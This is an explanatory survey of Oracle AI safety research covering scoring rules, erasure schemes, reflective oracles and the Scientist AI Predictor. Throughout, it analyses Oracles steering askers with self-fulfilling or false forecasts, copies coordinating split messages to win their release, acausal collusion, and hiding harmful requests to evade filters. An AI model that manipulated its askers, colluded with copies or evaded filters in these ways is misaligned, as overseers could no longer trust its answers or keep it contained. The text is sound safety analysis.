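Describing actions in enough detail to avoid the restaurant problem can produce an enormous list of them. Hudson shows that the asker can search the list without requesting a forecast for every action. They split the list in half and ask, for each half, what will happen if the final choice comes from it. They keep the better half and repeat until one action remains. A million actions take 20 rounds. In the lunch example, the professor could choose a cuisine first, then a restaurant and then a dish.

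The asker can also use a shortcut that needs only one comparison. They first have one Oracle predict which action they will choose, then have all the Oracles compare that action with the rest of the list, taken as a group. The final comparison uses zero-sum scoring, but the first prediction can't.

Both methods rely heavily on the assumption that the Oracles can predict how the rest of the search will go. To forecast the results of choosing from half a million actions, an Oracle has to predict which one the asker would eventually pick.

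### Experiments in a toy world

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring with small neural networks. The simulated world had eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another neural network, with random settings, determined the true probability of each outcome. A simulated asker with random preferences combined the forecasts optimistically and chose randomly among the actions, with higher expected value making an action more likely to be chosen.

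Hudson included the forecast's effect on the asker's choice when calculating each update, to remove the protection that ordinary gradient descent offers. The first experiment compared three kinds of training. One network trained for accuracy alone, and another trained against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. The third used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to produce two slightly different forecasts that competed with each other.

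The network trained for accuracy alone became the most accurate about the actions the asker took, because it steered the asker towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first, then fell sharply, and the benefit to the asker stopped growing. With either kind of competition, accuracy kept improving by both measures, and the asker continued to benefit.

Hudson explains why the steering grew worse during training. The less accurate the network was about an action, the more it gained by making the asker avoid it. Correcting the forecast might have led the asker to choose that action, so training discouraged the correction.

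In the second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer the asker and tried to train this out of them. Besides the two kinds of competition, he tested a method that stopped giving the network credit for its influence on the choice, much as training on historical data would. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as this method, because the two produce nearly identical updates. Competition between two different forecasts reduced the steering faster and further, and left the asker better off. Hudson suspects this is because the asker tried a wider range of actions during training.

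The results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used squared error, added more competitors or trained the networks on historical data first. But the networks were tiny, and Hudson had built in the calculation that made them steer. The near-identical updates also suggest that training a model to compete only with an exact copy of itself adds little to ordinary gradient descent. Zero-sum scoring may matter more when developers compare several models by their scores, since a model would no longer look better just because it had made the world more predictable.

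Zero-sum scoring is hard to combine with how developers train large models, which learn mostly from existing text before their answers affect anyone. In the discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, one participant doubted that training only on data where predictions have no effect could produce incentives that generalise as intended.

### Oracles that know different things

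Hudson's proofs assume that all the Oracles know the true probabilities, and he leaves open the case where they have different information. In that case, a better-informed Oracle can earn more by lying. Suppose one Oracle knows that the experienced builder has a 50% chance and the cheap builder a 25% chance, while its rival believes and reports chances of 40% and 45%. If the well-informed Oracle is honest, the optimistic city hires the experienced builder, and the Oracle earns 0.020 because its forecast is slightly better than its rival's. If it falsely gives the experienced builder a 40% chance, the city hires the cheap one. The Oracle then earns 0.086, because its honest 25% forecast for the cheap builder is much better than the rival's 45%.

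The well-informed Oracle steers the city to the worse builder because its rival's mistake is larger there, as with the forecaster in the solar example. Competition stops an Oracle from gaining from predictable outcomes, but the Oracle can still gain from its rival's ignorance if it knows where the rival is wrong. Hudson thinks this is less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model. The dropout experiment supports this, because the network didn't learn to lie under competition even though the two forecasts differed. But dropout creates random differences that neither forecaster can plan around, so the experiment doesn't cover an Oracle that knows where its rival is wrong.

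Paying experts in shares works better when they have different information. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's schemes, each expert reports what it has observed and what it would recommend for every possible set of observations by the others. The asker uses the reported observations to find each expert's recommendation, follows the majority, and pays each expert according to how well the result serves the asker. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium however the information is divided among the experts.

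The scheme restricts what the asker can reward. No expert may profit when the project fails, so nobody can bet against it. The asker also can't generally pay experts by how much they changed the asker's mind, as a prediction market does. A scheme that gives every expert a strict incentive to be honest must pay even those whose information turns out to be useless.

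## What happens when several Oracles answer, or predict one another?

An asker with several Oracles can make them compete, as in zero-sum joint scoring, but the Oracles may do better by cooperating at the asker's expense. Armstrong and O'Rourke show how this could happen with two low-bandwidth Oracles. The asker is confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but 5 bits allow only 32 answers, and the question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. So the asker gets the first 5 bits from Oracle A and the other 5 from Oracle B.

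Each half is harmless by itself. But the asker reads both, and 32 first halves combined with 32 second halves make 1,024 messages that nobody has checked. If one of these would persuade the asker to release the Oracles, Oracle A can send the first half and Oracle B the second.

### When splitting a question is safe

Suppose the asker can check only the complete answer. Each Oracle earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, but release is worth 10 to each of them. If A sends the dangerous half while B answers honestly, the combined answer is wrong and neither earns anything. A's better choice therefore depends on the probability q that B sends the matching dangerous half. The dangerous half earns A 10q on average, and the honest half earns 1 − q, so A does better with the dangerous half when q is above 1/11, or about 9%.

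The incentive changes if the asker can check A's half on its own, because the asker can then question A, score its half, reward it and shut it down before B answers. A would lose its reward by sending the dangerous half, and it gains nothing from a release after its episode ends. Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem with splitting a question in this way. Even so, the honest first half might happen to be the start of the dangerous message, and B could then finish the message alone. If the honest answer and the dangerous message are unrelated, the chance of this is 1 in 32.

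Some questions are easy to split between Oracles. If one of 1,024 servers has failed and they stand in 32 racks of 32, an engineer can ask A which rack it is in and confirm the answer before asking B which server it is. Finding the best of 1,024 drug candidates this way is harder. The asker could divide them into 32 groups, but confirming that A named the right group would mean testing the drugs in all the other groups too.

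### Asking again after an erasure

Counterfactual Oracles have a related problem. They earn a reward only when a random device erases their answer unread. An asker whose answer is erased will be tempted to put the same question to another Oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this, because if the first Oracle predicts that it will happen, it will forecast the wrong thing.

In their notation, the asker wants to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F when the device erases both Oracles' answers. But A's reward depends on what happens when the device erases A's answer, so A reports E(F | E₁). If the asker then turns to B, that figure includes the effect of people reading B's answer.

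In the earlier election example, the favourite has an 80% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing 80% lowers the chance to 69%. Suppose the asker consults B whenever the device erases A's answer, and gives up if it erases B's answer too. B then forecasts 80%. People read B's forecast in 99% of those cases, so A's best answer is 0.99 × 69% + 0.01 × 80%, or about 69%. In an ordinary episode, people read A's answer and mistake 69% for the favourite's chance without any forecast, which is actually 80%.

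If the asker kept trying new Oracles for as long as it took, each one would forecast the effect of the next one's answer. If we work back from the end of a long chain, the forecasts go through the same revisions as the honest forecaster's did earlier and settle near the fixed point of 73.4%. The erasures were meant to stop forecasts from depending on their own effects, but asking repeatedly reintroduces that dependence.

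An asker could cause this by accident. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want all their questions answered, and so to reword a lost question and ask it again. They also point out that telling an Oracle to imagine it doesn't exist wouldn't help, since people in that imagined world would have good reason to build another Oracle and ask it instead.

### Coordination without communication

Keeping A and B in separate rooms would stop them from making a plan, but they may not need one. If only one of the 1,024 messages is dangerous, each Oracle can work out which it is and send its own half. If several are dangerous, both Oracles have to pick the same one. With eight dangerous messages that have no halves in common, two Oracles choosing at random would match 12.5% of the time, which is still above the 9% at which the attempt is worthwhile. With 20 such messages, they would match only 5% of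 the time, unless one message stood out as the obvious choice.

Two copies of the same model have a further advantage, because if they run the same calculation on the same information, they will make the same choice even when no message stands out to anyone else. Rubi and Johannes distinguish a causal Oracle, which considers only what its own answer causes, from an acausal one, which also treats its answer as evidence of what copies and similar models will answer. Oracles can reason acausally about answers given at the same time, as well as about answers given at different times, which the section on short-sighted Oracles discussed.

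The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. A causal reasoner defects, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other copy does. An acausal reasoner expects the copy to make the same choice, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Cooperating can be better even if the players don't always match. If the other player makes the same choice with probability r, the expected payoff is 3r for cooperating and r + 5(1 − r) for defecting, so cooperating is better when r is above 5/7, about 71%.

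*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of agents that reason like this. These agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so they learn about others by learning about themselves. Two agents may be alike because they come from the same base model, or because they separately learned similar solutions to the same task. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an ideal agent which favours simple explanations will always assume some link between its own behaviour and its surroundings, because a world with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two different agents.

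The theorem is about idealised agents, and a forecasting model trained on old questions may never reason about its copies. But the theory suggests that using models from different developers won't necessarily remove the link between Oracles, since models that learn the same task from similar data may end up alike.

Linked reasoning would also undermine erasures. Suppose A is asked about a possible run on a bank and expects that, if the device erases its answer, the asker will consult a copy of A, which will say the same. In the earlier example, announcing that a run is certain makes its probability 94.6%, while announcing a 5% chance makes it 8.5%. Suppose the device also erases 1% of the copy's answers, which leaves the chance of a run at 5%. A's expected squared error is then about 0.063 if it predicts a certain run and 0.079 if it answers 5%. A does better by predicting the run, even though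 nobody reads its erased answer, because the copy's identical prediction helps to cause the run. Rubi and Johannes warn about this type of leak, in which the logical connection between an Oracle's answers lets a hidden prediction affect the world.

They expect that a causal Oracle would be more likely to make an obvious self-fulfilling prophecy at a critical moment, while an acausal one could manipulate people gradually by cooperating with its past and future copies.

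### Copies under zero-sum scoring

Under zero-sum joint scoring, each Oracle's reward is its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. If two copies are certain to give the same answers, their scores cancel and both get zero whether they are honest or lie, so neither has any incentive to be honest. This follows directly from the formula and is not one of Hudson's results. Hudson argues for honesty by treating the other Oracles' predictions as constant, but an acausal Oracle would not treat a copy's predictions that way.

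The earlier bridge example shows how the incentive fades. Suppose an Oracle considers reporting a 20% chance that the experienced builder will finish on time, when the true chance is 50%.

| Who else is forecasting | Expected payment for the false 20% |
|---|---|
| An honest Oracle with no link to the first | −0.223 |
| A copy that tells the same lie 90% of the time and is otherwise honest | −0.022 |
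| A copy that always tells the same lie | 0 |
| That copy and an honest, unlinked third Oracle | −0.112 |

With a perfect copy, lying neither raises nor lowers an Oracle's score. The copies therefore don't gain from steering the city towards a predictable builder, whereas a single Oracle rewarded for accuracy would. But any other motive, however weak, can then determine what they say. If the lie slightly improved their chance of release, the scoring would not discourage it.

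The last row of the table suggests that the best remedy is to add a competitor that isn't linked to the copies. The honest third Oracle still reports 50%, so the optimistic city hires the experienced builder, and each copy loses 0.112 for its false forecast. One independent Oracle is therefore enough to restore the incentive at half strength. Finding one is difficult because models from different developers may be more alike than they seem.

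Giving the Oracles different information also makes their answers less closely linked. But a well-informed Oracle can then gain by steering the asker towards whichever action its rival knows least about.

Hudson also proves that an asker can pick one of the Oracles at random and take the action that looks best according to its forecasts. This works if each Oracle treats its rivals' answers as fixed, because each might be the one the asker believes. It doesn't help with perfect copies, since both would give the same answer.

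An Oracle can still learn in training when its payment is always zero. Hudson trained a network against a frozen copy of itself, and the network became more accurate even though its payment was always exactly zero, because each update changed only the live network and held the copy's forecast constant. The zero payment is a problem when a trained Oracle reasons about its copies while choosing an answer, or when developers use these payments to compare models. If each model has competed only with a copy of itself, all of them will have scored zero, and the developers can't tell which are honest.

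### Forecasting each other's effects

Oracles can affect one another's answers even if none of them is trying to cooperate. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual Oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. OpenAI's Oracle forecasts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. But people will still read the answer from DeepMind's Oracle, so OpenAI's Oracle has to predict that answer and how people will react to it. DeepMind's Oracle has to do the same for OpenAI's.

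In the bank example, suppose two newspapers each have a counterfactual Oracle, A and B, and that if the device erases one forecast, readers respond to the other in the usual way. A's answer must then be f(B's answer), and B's must be f(A's answer), where f is the reaction function. Three pairs of answers satisfy both conditions: 10% from each Oracle, 60% from each, or 90% from each. These are the same three forecasts that are self-fulfilling for a single Oracle whose answers people read. Neither Oracle can gain by steering the outcome, but the method they use to find a consistent pair will select one of the three, and that selection may determine whether the bank survives.

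Rubi and Johannes state that only fixed points are stable in this situation. Self-defeating forecasts are an exception, as in the Covid example, where the government orders social distancing whenever a forecast makes an outbreak look likely. Suppose A forecasts a certain outbreak and B forecasts that there won't be one. If the device erases A's answer, the government reads only B's and does nothing, so there is an outbreak and A's forecast is correct. If it erases B's answer, the government reads only A's and orders distancing, so there is no outbreak and B's forecast is correct. Each Oracle gets a perfect score, but in an ordinary week the government receives two confident, contradictory forecasts.

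The simplest remedy in theory is to erase all the answers together. If two companies each erase 1% of their answers independently, both answers to the same question will be erased only about once in 10,000 questions, which is far too rare for training. A shared device could erase both answers 1% of the time, but competing companies would have to agree to use it, and the agreement would have to include every Oracle that people listen to.

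Rubi and Johannes suggest another way to stop the regress. An Oracle could forecast what would happen if people read the output of a simple, fixed formula instead of its own answer. If the formula always gave the favourite an 80% chance, the Oracle would answer 69%. But people would read 69%, not 80%, so the forecast would still describe a slightly different world from theirs. Someone else would have to choose the formula so that the Oracle couldn't exploit the choice.

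### Reflective oracles

The examples of mutual prediction so far have had at least one consistent pair of answers, but some games seem to have none. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ. Suppose both players are computer programs that have read each other's code. If A predicted that B would show heads, A would show heads too. But B could predict this and show tails, so A would switch to tails, and so on. The programs can't find the answer by running each other either, because each would wait forever for the other to finish.

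*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solves this with a mathematical device called a reflective oracle. Here, "oracle" is a term from the theory of computation for an imaginary device that instantly answers questions of a certain type, including ones that no program could answer. It isn't an AI system and has no reward or human readers.

A program can ask a reflective oracle whether some program M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. The oracle is called "reflective" because M can also consult it, even about M's own output.

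This randomness at the threshold prevents a contradiction. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always return 0, and if it always said no, the program would always return 1, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle can be consistent only by saying yes exactly half the time. The program then returns 1 with a probability of one half, which is the threshold at which the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues use a general fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle can answer every such question consistently, for all programs at once.

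To choose between two actions, a player asks the oracle about a small program that returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2

where u(1) and u(0) are the player's expected payoffs from the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is above one half exactly when action 1 is better, so the player takes action 1 if the oracle says yes and action 0 if it says no.

In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let a and b be the probabilities that A and B show heads. A wins with probability b by showing heads and 1 − b by showing tails, so the formula gives b, and A in effect asks the oracle whether b is above one half. For B, the formula gives 1 − a. If b were above one half, A would always show heads, so 1 − a would be 0 and B would always show tails. But then b would be 0, which is a contradiction. A value of b below one half also leads to a contradiction, so b must be exactly one half,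 and by similar reasoning so must a. All the randomness in the players' choices comes from the oracle.

This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that players who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that leads them to play it.

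The result shows that mutual prediction can be consistent, but it doesn't determine which consistent answer the players reach. If two drivers only want to keep to the same side of the road, one reflective oracle makes both keep left and another makes both keep right. A third makes each driver choose at random, so they collide half the time.

### Choosing the answer that is best for the players

Scott Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles*, a series of forum posts from 2017, proposed choosing among reflective oracles by how well the players do under each one. The chosen oracle should be Pareto-optimal, meaning no other consistent oracle would make one player better off without making another worse off.

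Take a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, in which each player cooperates with exactly the probability that the other does. If both cooperate with probability x, their behaviour is consistent whatever x is, so a reflective oracle could settle on any value. If they act independently, each has an expected payoff of

3x² + 5x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + 3x − x²

This rises steadily from 1 when x = 0 to 3 when x = 1. A Pareto-optimal oracle would therefore make both players certain to cooperate.

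The method can only choose among answers that are already consistent. If the two players maximise their own payoffs and reason causally, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so the method cannot select a better outcome. It must also limit which programs' preferences count in which choices. For every program that would benefit from a change, another possible program has the opposite preferences, so if all their preferences counted, almost any choice would be Pareto-optimal.

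The most serious limitation for Oracle AI is that the outcome is good for the players, who don't include the asker. If the two newspapers' Oracles were players who cared about accuracy, this rule would reject a 60% chance of a bank run because both would have a higher expected error, but it would rank 10% and 90% equally. When two Oracles each supply half an answer, the best outcome for both is the message that gets them released, so a device that helped them find it would help them collude.

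### Learning to predict each other

Most of this theory assumes that the players know each other's programs. Real Oracles would have to learn how others behave, which raises the grain of truth problem from game theory. A player can learn to predict an opponent only if it starts by giving some probability to the opponent's actual strategy. But the opponent is learning too, and its best strategy depends on what it believes about the player. Adding that strategy to the player's list of possibilities changes the player's own best strategy, which may then be missing from the opponent's list.

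*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a list of strategies that is complete in the required sense. The list contains every strategy that an ordinary program could follow, and the best responses of players whose beliefs cover the whole list. In a repeated game whose rules they know, such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium. In repeated matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round learn to show heads about half the time. Players who don't know the rules can also end up close to a Nash equilibrium by regularly picking one theory of the game at random, favouring likelier theories, and acting on it for a while.

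A computer can approximate some of these oracles by producing a series of guesses that eventually approach the right answers, but nobody could ever tell how close the current guess was.

The proofs also require all the players to use the same reflective oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real players. They suggest it might be reasonable for partly cooperative groups, such as members of a common culture. Among AI systems, copies of one model seem to fit best, since they would settle ties in the same way. Competing companies' Oracles have no shared way of settling ties, so the theory gives less assurance that they would learn to predict each other. Meulemans and colleagues offer an alternative called the Reflective Universal Inductor, an ideal predictor that can reason consistently about worlds containing agents that use the same predictor, but it also relies on the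 agents having something in common.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, applies reflective oracles to a single ideal predictor, whose theories can then use its own forecasts. Suppose every second digit in a sequence repeats the one before it, while the rest follow no pattern that a program could reproduce. The standard ideal predictor can fail to learn even this simple rule. A predictor with a reflective oracle does learn it, because one of its theories can apply the rule where it works and use the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else.

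Kusum also limits how much correcting such a predictor's forecasts could improve them. If a rule for adjusting the forecasts takes 100 bits to describe, the adjusted forecasts can't beat the originals by more than about 69 points of log score plus a constant, however many forecasts there are and even if the forecasts affect the outcomes. However, this limit compares both sets of forecasts on the outcomes that actually occurred, so it doesn't favor one self-fulfilling forecast over another.

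## Can an Oracle be trained to have no stake in the outcome?

Erasures, short lists and zero-sum scoring are all ways to restrain an Oracle that may care about the effects of its answers. Another approach is to train an Oracle that doesn't care about them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call such a system disinterested in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They describe earlier work on Oracles as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They plan instead to train the contained system in a way that makes it very unlikely to develop preferences at all.

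### Language models as predictors

In an earlier proposal, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues treated an ordinary language model as a predictor of text and asked how people could use it safely. For example, someone with a hard research problem could give the model the opening of a paper by an excellent researcher, and the model would predict the rest. It could do this without any preference about whether the problem was solved, or about anything else. They thought a model trained only to predict was less likely than other kinds to end up with the wrong goal, because prediction is a simple goal.

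The main danger they saw was that the model might predict what another AI would write. Suppose it expects people to write 99% of next year's papers and AI systems to write 1%, but considers an AI's paper 200 times as likely to contain a breakthrough. If the opening of the paper implies a breakthrough, the chance that its author is an AI becomes

(0.01 × 200) / (0.01 × 200 + 0.99) = 67%

If that AI had hidden aims, an accurate prediction of its paper would include any manipulation the AI would have put in it. The model would then pass on that manipulation even if it had no aims of its own. Hubinger and colleagues suggested wording the request to make a human author more likely, for instance by describing a world in which nobody had built powerful AI. This gets harder as the request becomes more ambitious, because fewer people could plausibly have written the answer.

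### From claims to probabilities

The central component of Scientist AI, which Bengio and others proposed in 2025, is the Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true. A language model instead estimates how a document is likely to continue, and the two estimates can differ when people write things that are false. The 2026 paper sets out a safety argument for the Predictor.

The first step is to convert the training texts into records of who said what, which Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualisation. If a Flat Earth Society web page states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the training data records that the society made this claim in 2025. Whether the claim is true remains an open question for the Predictor. Even "Hello!" becomes a record that a particular person said it. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements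 go into the data as facts.

This conversion should also keep the Predictor from adopting the goals expressed in its training texts. If somebody writes that they would do anything to avoid being switched off, the Predictor has to explain why they wrote it, but doesn't learn to write such things itself. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, suggest that imitating human drives could explain why current AI systems sometimes misbehave in ways that serve no goal the user set, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems.

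In the second step, the Predictor learns to estimate the probability of any statement, given the records and a starting assumption that favours simple explanations. Suppose a company says its product is safe. Before hearing this, the Predictor puts the chance that the product is safe at 70%. It also expects the company to call the product safe 95% of the time if it is safe and 80% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the product is safe is now

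(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 73%

The company's statement makes little difference, because the company would probably have said the same thing anyway. If an independent laboratory that is right 90% of the time then finds the product safe, the chance that it is safe rises to 96%.

Most texts don't have labels showing which of their claims are true, so the Predictor has to infer this. A second trained component, the Explainer, generates statements that might explain a record. When the record is a claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement and uses these estimates to improve its answer. Bengio and colleagues expect the statement "the product is safe" to keep its ordinary meaning because one fact can explain many records, such as test results, customer complaints and competitors' statements.

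They call the resulting answers honest, meaning that the answers reflect the evidence and have no strategic purpose. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor or the Predictor hasn't had enough computing time.

### Learning without feedback from answers

The third part of the design is consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of the system's deployed answers never influence how it is updated or selected. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records. Developers can't reward it for an outcome that its answers caused, and they can't choose between two versions by comparing how accurate each was in use. The restriction on choosing between versions prevents the problem that Krueger and colleagues found, where selection favoured systems that changed the world to suit their predictions.

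The Predictor can still learn about consequences, and developers can ask it what would happen if it announced a particular forecast. Developers can add the observed consequences of an answer to the data for a future Predictor, but they can't use them to grade the current one. Over several generations, this resembles the repeated retraining discussed earlier, so an early forecast could still affect which self-fulfilling forecast later versions settle on, though nobody would be selecting for that effect.

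Bengio and colleagues also define the idea mathematically, using symmetry. For example, an Oracle might forecast the probability that a marker on a number line will move one step right rather than one step left. If it announces any probability from 25% to 75%, that becomes the true probability. An Oracle with the goal of getting the marker to +5 could then steer it there while keeping every forecast accurate, by announcing 75% whenever the marker was below +5 and 25% whenever it was above.

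But nothing in the evidence distinguishes left from right, so a consequence-invariant Oracle must give mirror-image forecasts at mirror-image positions. If it announces 75% at +3, it must announce 25% at −3, which pushes the marker away from +5. It therefore can't steer the marker to +5 from both sides. It could still steer the marker to 0, because that requires pushing in opposite directions on the two sides, which mirror-image forecasts can do.

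The protection is only as strong as the symmetry in the question, and a bank's failure and survival are not symmetric in the way that left and right are. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyse how much protection remains when the symmetry is imperfect. They also require the training process to be symmetric, rather than every Predictor it produces, because a half-trained Predictor will make lopsided errors. They acknowledge that this requirement is hard to test from outside.

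### Withholding harmful answers

A disinterested Predictor would answer a dangerous question as readily as a harmless one. Bengio and colleagues therefore surround it with ordinary software, called the scaffold, that decides which answers to release. The scaffold's guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If releasing the answer would increase the risk too much, the guardrail withholds it.

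The guardrail measures the increase in log-odds, which are the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. If an answer raises the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, the log-odds rise by 1.12, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer. But an answer that raised the chance from 40% to 52% would pass, because the log-odds rise by only 0.49. The same threshold can therefore allow larger increases in probability for common harms than for rare ones.

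The method also assumes that saying nothing is safer than answering, which isn't true when the answer would warn of a flood. Bengio and colleagues note that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

The same arrangement could supervise an agent. In an example from Lu and Bengio, an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. They present the Predictor as one safeguard alongside access controls, independent checks and human approval.

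### What the safety theorem says

Training normally stops before the Predictor's answers match the ideal ones, and some imperfect Predictors might be dangerous. The main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training will produce a dangerous one. To apply it, designers specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and decide how much extra risk of that event they will accept. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail adds more than the accepted risk, compared with never answering.

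Bengio and colleagues group the possible Predictors into bands with similar training losses. At every step of training,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

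The proof only has to average over the bands, so the result depends mostly on its assumptions. One assumption is that, for some fixed C, training never makes dangerous Predictors more than C times as common within their band. Training also can't reach any set of Predictors that had zero probability at the start. Consequence-invariance makes a small C more plausible by removing any direct reward for steering the world, but dangerous Predictors might still share some other feature that training favours.

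The theorem is also of little use unless R is tiny. Bengio and colleagues argue that R would be tiny because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor supervising a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns. If 1% of Predictors erred on any given turn, and the errors were independent, the share erring on all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

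Independence is a poor assumption for a neural network, because one mistake in what it has learned can affect thousands of answers. If the Predictor learned that a certain comforting tone was always harmless, it might approve all 10,000 replies for that reason. The share of dangerous Predictors could then be closer to 1% than to the tiny figure above. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous and argue that such misunderstandings should be rare, but they haven't shown this for any particular kind of harm.

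The broader safety argument also needs assumptions about the ideal answers. It assumes that even a perfect Predictor would be safe behind its guardrail over a long series of questions. Suppose 100 answers each add 0.1 to the log-odds of some harm. Each would fall below a guardrail threshold of 0.5, but if the effects added up, they would raise the chance of harm from 1% to over 99%. The data and starting assumptions must also be neutral, meaning that nobody has chosen them to make honest answers lead to harm. The theorem measures risk by what the evidence supports, so it doesn't cover dangers that the evidence doesn't reveal.

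Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. A search that found many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but a search that found none wouldn't prove it. A simpler result doesn't rely on the assumption about C. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal answers and becomes as safe as they are. This result doesn't cover a system that its developers deploy before its answers are close enough to the ideal ones.

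The theorem covers harm from the Predictor's hidden aims or coordinated errors. It doesn't cover misuse by people, errors caused by too little data or computing power, or the safety of agents that developers build around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberately deceptive queries and interactions between several Predictors, so the theorem doesn't cover linked Oracles like those in the previous section.

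The 2026 paper lists requirements for a system and reports no experiments with a trained Predictor. It states what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, so developers would have to train a large model from scratch on converted data. To get evidence without training from scratch, Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting an existing model with their training method and comparing its safety and accuracy. They also propose checking whether the Predictor answers consistently when a question is paraphrased or translated, and whether it treats "experts say this is true" differently from "this is true".

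### Could the Predictor still acquire aims?

Rubi and Johannes argued that records of the past can't determine how an Oracle will behave once its answers matter. Consequence-invariant training reduces this problem by using more specific questions, such as "If you announced 80%, how likely would the event be?" Each question specifies the announcement, so the Predictor doesn't have to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. Developers could also set up small situations in which a forecast changes the outcome, and add the results to the training data.

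However, a Predictor that had learned to pursue some outcome could answer all the training questions correctly and lie later. For example, it might falsely claim that announcing 80% would cause panic, so that the scaffold announces something else. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor, though they don't claim this is impossible, because nothing in the training rewards the extra aim and the Predictor would have to coordinate its lies across many questions, which few would do by accident.

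The Predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next. This makes it harder to carry out a plan over many answers, but copies of a system can still coordinate without communicating if they all reason in the same way.

People might also fail to discover what the Predictor has worked out internally, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer helps by stating the reasons for an answer in sentences, which the Predictor must each rate for truth. If the reasons don't support the conclusion, the inconsistency raises the training loss. But some of the Predictor's internal knowledge may never appear in words, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved this problem.

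The Predictor might also treat "this policy will reduce crime" as meaning "experts would say that this policy will reduce crime", because it rarely sees confirmed facts outside science and mathematics. Bengio and colleagues reply that the real meaning explains more of the evidence. Their argument seems most convincing where later events regularly prove the experts wrong. If the available evidence contains the same mistake the experts make, both meanings will fit the data about equally well.

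Developers may also prefer systems that act, for the commercial reasons discussed earlier. The Scientist AI design allows such systems by putting the goals and planning in the scaffold, where people can inspect them, while the Predictor only forecasts. But this reintroduces the agents that the theorem excludes.

### Filters and public advice

The guardrail is a filter, and Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but a faster filter doesn't. They also found a setting in which filtering the model's outputs is infeasible. Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions. They concluded that filters outside a model can't make it safe.

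These results apply most clearly when a filter uses less computing power than the system it guards. In the basic Scientist AI design, the same Predictor answers the question and assesses the answer's risks, so the filter needn't be weaker than the system. It could become weaker if developers limited its computing time to save money, or used it to supervise a more capable agent. The proofs also concern models constructed so that bad prompts exist, so they can't be used to estimate how often filters would fail in ordinary use.

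A second limit applies even to an Oracle with perfect knowledge. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* considers an Oracle that advises both a defender and an attacker but can't tell them apart. In a broad class of games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the Oracle can't always help the defender find her best strategy without also letting the attacker find his. This result assumes that the attacker can compute at least as well as the defender and can solve the equations that give his best strategy once he knows hers.

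In a simple example, a defender and an attacker each search one of two places for treasure and share it if both find it. Each gets half on average. If the Oracle tells only the defender where the treasure is, her average share rises to three quarters. If it tells both of them, each gets half, as before, so public advice doesn't help her. In other games, revealing only some of the facts can help the defender without helping the attacker, but the Oracle has to know which facts to reveal.

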